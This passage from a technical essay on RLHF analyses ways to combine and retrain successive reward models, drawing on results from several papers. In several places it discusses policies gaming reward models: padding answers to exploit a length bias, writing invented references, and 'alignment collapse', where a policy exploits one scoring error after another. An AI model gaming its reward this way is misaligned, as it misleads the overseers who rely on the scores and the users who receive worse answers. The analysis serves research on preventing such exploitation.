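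4. A new copy of the original reward model trains on the remaining pairs, together with the preference pairs from step 1.
5. The policy continues training with DPO, now using the updated reward model.

The researchers used Llama 3 8B Instruct as the policy and a reward model of the same size. They divided about 60,000 prompts into three parts, two for training the policy and one for updating the reward model. For comparison, they also trained the policy on all three parts with a fixed reward model. The table shows length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, judged by GPT-4. The original policy had a win rate of 23.1%.

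| Method | First policy update | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model updated after the first policy update | 38.4% | 54.1% | none |
| Fixed reward model | 33.6% | 43.4% | 47.2% |

The updated reward model can't explain the whole difference, because Mutual-Taught was already 4.8 points ahead after the first policy update, when both methods used the original reward model. Its rule for choosing the best saved version of the policy may account for some of this lead. Clearer evidence that the updated reward model helps comes from a separate test in which Shi and colleagues trained a different policy, Mistral 7B, against each reward model. Its win rate was 42.0% with the original and 46.8% with the updated one.

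Training the reward model on both kinds of pairs worked better than training it on either kind alone. With only the pairs labelled by the original reward model, the policy's score fell by 6.3 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 3.5 points on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult technical questions. With only the comparisons between policies, the policy's score fell less, but the reward model became slightly less accurate. The researchers think the older labels helped the reward model retain what it had already learned.

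On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, average accuracy rose from 84.7% to 87.0%. The whole increase came from reasoning questions, where accuracy rose from 86.4% to 95.7%. Accuracy on ordinary chat fell slightly, from 99.4% to 98.2%.

At each update, Shi and colleagues restarted the reward model from its original version to avoid overfitting to repeated prompts, but continued training the policy from the previous update. They then ran another round on the same prompts, restarting both the policy and the reward model from their original versions and using the previous round's models only to produce better training data. Both improved further. The paper doesn't report a version without restarts, so it's unclear how much restarting contributed to this improvement.

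The method also works only if the policy has really improved. If the policy has learned to pad its answers because the reward model overrates length, the method will label padded answers as better and train the next reward model to prefer them. The filter won't remove these pairs, because it uses scores from the reward model that overrates length. Human comparisons between the two policies would reveal the mistake, unless the judges also overrate length.

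### When a developer can't pool the data

Pooling requires the old comparisons, which a developer may not have. It may have to delete users' data after a fixed period, or it may have received a reward model from a partner that won't share the comparisons behind it. The developer's only record of what earlier judges preferred is then the old reward models. The simulation's results at 160 million parameters suggest that score averaging could recover much of the benefit of pooling in such cases.

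The computation needed for retraining can be another reason to combine models. Suppose that each round collects n comparisons and that policy optimisation requires scores for m responses. Training on one comparison takes roughly six times as much computation as scoring one response, because the network processes two responses and the backward pass for each takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. In round k, pooling adds (k − 1)n comparisons to each pass through the training data, which takes about as much computation as scoring 6(k − 1)n responses. Score averaging requires k − 1 additional scores for each of the m responses. With one pass through the data, averaging therefore needs less computation than pooling if m is less than about 6n, whatever the round.

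The *Llama 2* figures meet this condition. PPO ran for 200 to 400 steps with 512 responses per step, or about 100,000 to 200,000 in total. With 70,000 comparisons per batch, the limit is 420,000 responses, so averaging would have taken less computation than retraining on all the data. With smaller batches or longer policy training, pooling would take less.

Memory can be a bigger obstacle than computation, because score averaging normally keeps all k networks loaded during policy optimisation. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* calls this infeasible for sufficiently large language models. Parameter averaging avoids the problem if the reward models started from the same network, and it did about as well as score averaging in the four-round simulation.

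A developer who has lost the first batch but kept π₀ and R₁ can also build a substitute for it. π₀ generates new pairs of responses, R₁ labels them, and the developer adds them to the training data for the next reward model. R₁ was trained on responses like these, so its labels should be more reliable than the scores that averaging would take from it on a later policy's responses. Shi and colleagues' experiment gives this idea some support, because labels from the original reward model improved the mixture. But the substitute batch will repeat R₁'s mistakes. And if the developer had to delete the original data for legal reasons, the same rules may restrict the use of models trained on that data, such as R₁.

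## When the policy shapes the data for the next reward model

Forecasting theory usually treats a structural break, such as a war or a new tax, as outside the forecaster's control. In RLHF the developer causes much of the break, because optimising the policy against the combined score S₄ changes the responses from which R₅ learns. Economic forecasts can also change what they predict, and *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) traces the study of this effect back almost a century. The Bates–Granger formula takes the forecasts' errors as given, but when a policy generates the data, the combination weights also affect which errors the next round can correct.

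### Which errors the next batch contains

If the combined score overrates a kind of response, the policy writes it more often, so judges see it and the next reward model can learn to mark it down. The policy almost stops writing a kind that the score underrates, which leaves the next reward model few examples from which to correct the mistake. With β at 0.1, a one-point underestimate makes a response about 22,000 times rarer than an equally good alternative. Even if a batch of 70,000 comparisons, or 140,000 responses, contained only these two kinds, the underrated one would appear about six times.

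In the earlier example with four reward models, the combining rule affects which answers appear in the fifth batch. Under the worst-case score, the good new kind of answer scores 2.5 points below the honest response, so it disappears from the batch and R₁'s mistake about it goes uncorrected. Under take-last, the policy writes invented references, which is bad for users but gives R₅ examples from which to relearn to penalize them. Under the mean, the policy exploits the old loophole and judges mark it down again. This helps only slowly, because R₂ to R₄ already give the loophole 0 points. If R₅ does too, the mean falls from 2 to 1.6, which is still above the honest response's 1.5. The loophole loses only after a sixth model also gives it 0.

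A cautious rule for combining reward models protects users now but can give the next reward model less to learn from. A developer can reduce this problem by collecting part of each batch from a second policy, which is optimised against a different combination and whose responses only judges see.

A reward model may remain exploitable even after training on its errors. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) retrained a reward model on exploits found during policy training, but the policy still learned to exploit it. The reward model's accuracy on test comparisons was 78.5% before retraining and 78.6% afterwards. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), warns that a policy and a continually updated evaluator can settle on a new form of exploitation that is harder to notice.

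### Loops that settle and loops that don't

*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) studies models that change the data on which they later retrain. In one example, the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts more than ½, and 1 otherwise. Judges could behave like this if they tired of what they had been reading and preferred short answers after a batch of long ones, and long answers after short ones. A model that retrains on only the newest outcome alternates between 0 and 1 forever, while one that retrains on all past outcomes predicts their average, which approaches ½, the best prediction available.

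Their general theorem covers a developer who retrains on all the data so far, then switches at random among the successive models, using each equally often. The loss must be strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards by at least some minimum amount in every direction and so has a single lowest point. On the data that this mix of models generates, no single model would beat the mix by more than a margin that shrinks roughly as (log T)/T, where T is the number of rounds. The theorem assumes nothing about how the models affect the data.

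This gives limited support to pooled data and equal shares. The rotation is stable, meaning the developer gains nothing by retraining on the data the rotation produces, but another set of models might produce better data. A random rotation also differs from an average of scores or parameters. Farina and Perdomo cite an earlier proof that a model with averaged parameters is stable, but the proof requires the models to influence the data only weakly.

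Some loops fail to settle because the judges' preferences form a cycle. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) analyses methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, where each round's policy helps supply the next round's responses and reference policy. If judges as a group prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, training can cycle among the three without end when updates are large and most responses come from the current policy. When preferences have a clear order, the same settings can make the policy write almost only the top response.

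Hardt proves that retraining finds the same answer whatever the mix of responses, if the model is flexible enough, data are unlimited and every kind of response still appears. A less flexible model's best fit differs from policy to policy, and Ackermann and colleagues point out that more data from an old policy can't remove the resulting error. The feedback loop can therefore do damage when the reward model is too simple, data are scarce, some responses vanish, or the policy's output changes what judges prefer.

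### The policy as leader, the reward model as follower

Gauthier and colleagues describe the loop as a game in which one player moves first and the other responds. The policy, with parameters θ, is the leader. The reward model is the follower, and its parameters take the values φ*(θ) that best fit the judgments of the policy's responses. Let J(θ, φ) be the policy's average score minus its KL penalty. A policy that allows for the follower's response should maximise J(θ, φ*(θ)), and by the chain rule the gradient of this has two parts:

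∂J/∂θ + (∂J/∂φ)(dφ*/dθ).

The first part is the usual policy gradient, which treats the reward model as fixed. The second, the "steering" term, measures how a change in the policy's responses would alter the next reward model and, through it, the policy's score. Standard algorithms such as PPO leave out the steering term.

The missing term can discourage exploitation. If the reward model overrates a response, new labels will pull that response's score down, so writing it now lowers the policy's future score. Writing an underrated response raises the future score. Gauthier and colleagues argue that a policy trained without this term exploits one error after another. By the time retraining corrects an error, the policy has moved on to responses that the reward model has not yet learned to score accurately. They call this "alignment collapse".

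The full steering term also favours any response that raises the next reward model's average score, whether or not the increase is deserved, so a policy could gain by writing responses that make the reward model score other responses too highly. The practical version counts only how training on a response changes that response's own score.

The derivation assumes that the reward model's loss is strongly convex, so that φ* is unique and changes smoothly with θ. It also assumes that the reward model is trained nearly to convergence between policy updates. Gauthier and colleagues checked the first assumption at 81 points in a simulation with a small neural network, and it failed at every one. Their simplified correction still pointed in nearly the same direction as the full formula's correction. But without strong convexity, the full formula may not describe how the reward model responds.

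Their proof that standard training ends in the wrong place covers only a narrow case, in which the reward model is linear and the true reward has a single peak. The policy can then move only along the line set by the reward model's initial parameters, and it stops beyond the best point on that line. A linear model can't represent a peak, so the proof assumes a reward model with too little capacity to fit the true reward.

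### Extrapolating from two successive models

The practical correction estimates the reward model's error from its latest change. Suppose that the reward model learns from numerical ratings, with loss ½(R(y) − r(y))², where r is the true reward. One training step on response y with learning rate η changes the parameters by −η(Rₜ₋₁(y) − r(y))∇R(y), where ∇R(y) is the gradient of the score with respect to the parameters. For a small step, the score therefore changes by

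Rₜ(y) − Rₜ₋₁(y) ≈ −c(Rₜ₋₁(y) − r(y)), with c = η‖∇R(y)‖².

The score falls if the old model overrated the response and rises if it underrated it. Gauthier and colleagues add a multiple g of this change to the current score:

Rₜ + g(Rₜ − Rₜ₋₁) = (1 + g)Rₜ − gRₜ₋₁.

Extrapolation adds g times the latest change in score to the new score, which gives the older reward model a negative weight. If a response's score has just fallen from 5 to 4, averaging the two models gives 4.5, while extrapolation with g = 1 gives 3. If each step removes half the remaining error, the correct score is 3. More generally, if each step removes a fraction c of the error, the best value is g = (1 − c)/c. But c varies between responses, so no single g is right for all of them.

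Extrapolation also magnifies noise. If both models' errors have a variance of 1 and a correlation of ρ, the variance of the combined error is

(1 + g)² + g² − 2g(1 + g)ρ = 1 + 2g(1 + g)(1 − ρ).

| Combination | Weights on newer and older model | Error variance, ρ = 0.9 | Error variance, ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal average | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| Take-last | 1, 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Extrapolation, g = 0.5 | 1.5, −0.5 | 1.15 | 1.75 |
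| Extrapolation, g = 1 | 2, −1 | 1.40 | 3.00 |

At a correlation of 0.9 and g = 1, the variance rises by 40%, which raises the earlier bound on how far a search can overrate its winner by 18%. Extrapolation can still help if the newer model has a large systematic error. Suppose each round halves this error, so that g = 1 removes what is left. The mean squared error then falls only if the newer model's systematic error is above √0.4, or about 0.63 points, which is large enough for the correction to outweigh the added noise.

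The Bates–Granger formula can also give the older model a negative weight, but only when the older model has larger errors than the newer one. The argument for extrapolation depends on a trend in the errors, which the formula doesn't include.

### What the experiments tested

In the first experiment, a policy chose points in a ten-dimensional space where the true reward was known and had a single peak of height 10. In each of 4,000 iterations, the policy took 15 training steps, and then a reward model with two layers of 32 units trained on the 50 most recent points, five of them new. With standard training, the policy approached the peak at first but then drifted away. With the steering correction, it came close to the peak.

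This version of the correction used the true reward, which a developer never has. The researchers also avoided most of the collapse without any correction, either by enlarging the reward model's layers to 256 units or by keeping all past data. Keeping all past data let standard training approach the peak even with the small reward model, but keeping only the last 500 points was not reliably enough. Pooling all the data solved much of the problem here, as in the four-round experiment.

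The second experiment trained Llama-3.2-1B for 500 iterations, with one prompt per iteration. The policy generated eight short responses to each prompt, then trained on the one with the highest corrected score. A frozen copy of the same language model supplied the "true" preferences, based on the probability it assigned to each response. Only the reward model's final scoring layer was trainable. Because the reward model learned from comparisons, the correction used the change in the difference between a response's score and a reference response's score, rescaled by how sensitive the scores were to the parameters.

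Another language model then compared the trained policies' answers on 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. The win rates exclude ties.

| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction from true preferences, against standard training | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Correction from successive reward models, against standard training | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |
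| True preferences, against successive reward models | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.8% |

Only the second row matters to a developer, and it is weak evidence. Its p-value of 0.029 comes from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give 0.057. If each tie counts as half a win, the win rate is 52.5%. Training also used a single random seed, so the test doesn't account for variation between runs.

The estimate was better than this small gain suggests. It correctly identified whether the reward model was overconfident or underconfident for 93% of the candidate responses, and for over 99% of those with above-median errors. The correction changed the selected response in 45% of iterations. Its weaker result may therefore be due more to errors in the size of the estimated corrections than in their direction.

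The two reward models were also only one parameter update apart, and each update used four prompts. R₃ and R₄ may differ by tens of thousands of comparisons and a full training run from scratch. The small-step approximation doesn't cover such a change, and the experiment didn't test one.

### Updating the reward model during policy training

R2M, a method from Huang and colleagues, also updates the reward model after every policy step, but it never extrapolates. It changes only the scoring layer and a small attention layer that brings in the policy's internal states. The attention layer gradually gains weight relative to the reward model's own representation of the response.

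The table compares R2M with simpler alternatives, all using the same reinforcement learning algorithm. The chat policy is Llama 3 8B and the summary policy is Pythia 2.8B.

| Reward model | Chat win rate | Summary win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 30.2% | 75.3% |
| Trained further on labelled comparisons, then fixed | 32.2% | 67.3% |
| Scoring layer updated during policy training | 31.8% | 66.9% |
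| R2M | 38.2% | 81.6% |

Frequent updates alone therefore helped little with chat and made summaries worse. The policy's internal states seem to account for most of R2M's advantage. When the researchers replaced them with random noise, the chat win rate fell to 26.4%, below that of the fixed reward model. With the real states, the reward model's accuracy on test comparisons rose from 72.3% to 78.6% without any new human labels.

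R2M takes its labels from the reward model's own scores, so it can reinforce errors that outside labels, such as those Gauthier and colleagues use, would correct. Extrapolating from successive R2M reward models could therefore amplify those errors.

A second part of R2M's loss pushes apart the scores of responses to the same prompt. Huang and colleagues argue that random errors cancel out over many prompts, so pushing scores apart should mainly enlarge real differences. But this argument doesn't cover consistent errors, such as a preference for longer answers.

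In Hardt's analysis of language models retrained on their own text, an ideal retraining step leaves the model unchanged if all the new data come from the model itself. If a fixed 10% of the data comes from a reliable outside source and the rest from the latest model, the error shrinks by 10% each round, and about 12% of the initial error remains after 20 rounds. By analogy, even a modest share of fresh human labels in each update could keep a reward model that labels its own training data from drifting indefinitely.

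### Telling correction from noise

Three successive reward models can show whether their changes form a trend. Suppose that each change is b times the one before. Hardt shows that the sequence then heads towards

(Rₜ − bRₜ₋₁)/(1 − b),

which is the extrapolation formula with g = b/(1 − b). To estimate b, the developer scores the same responses with all three models, standardises the scores, multiplies the two successive changes for each response, and divides the sum of these products by the sum of the squared earlier changes.

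| Pattern of changes | b | Weight on newest model | Weight on previous model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each change continues the last at half its size | 0.5 | 2 | −1 |
| Successive changes are unrelated | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Independent noise around a fixed value | −0.5 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Each change fully reverses the last | −1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Extrapolation, take-last and averaging each suit a different pattern of change. The last row fits Farina and Perdomo's alternating example, where the average of 0 and 1 is the right answer. For independent noise, the formula gives some averaging, but less than the equal weights that would be best, because Hardt's calculation assumes no noise. Noise also hides real trends. If the true b is 0.5 and independent noise contributes as much as the trend to the size of the earlier change, the estimate of b is zero.

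Hardt notes that the estimate also fails when the underlying signal or the model's influence varies over time, because the ratio of successive changes then no longer identifies b. Giving judges new instructions between rounds would cause this problem.

A steady trend can also lead in the wrong direction. Suppose R₃ gives an invented reference 0 points, and R₄, trained only on its own batch, gives it 5 because that batch lacks examples of invented references. Extrapolating with g = 1 gives it 10, which doubles the error. Pooling makes this less likely because R₄ then learns from the old examples too.

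When the data are pooled, extrapolation amounts to giving the newest batch more weight. If each model roughly reflects the average of its training data and the batches are equal in size, 2R₄ − R₃ gives half the weight to the fourth batch and a sixth to each of the first three. With g = 3, the fourth batch gets all the weight. A developer can get this effect by weighting the comparisons directly when training R₄, which avoids subtracting one network's errors from another's.

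The most direct test is for the developer to collect pairs that R₃ and R₄ rank differently, keep them out of training, and ask judges which response is better. If judges side with R₄ about half the time, the change is mostly noise, and averaging is reasonable. With 400 pairs, the standard error is 2.5 percentage points, so a result of 60% would be clear evidence that R₄ has improved. That would justify trusting R₄ more than R₃, but it wouldn't justify giving R₃ a negative weight. To test extrapolation, the developer needs judgments on pairs that R₄ and the extrapolated score rank differently, including some responses with faults that the current policy no longer shows.
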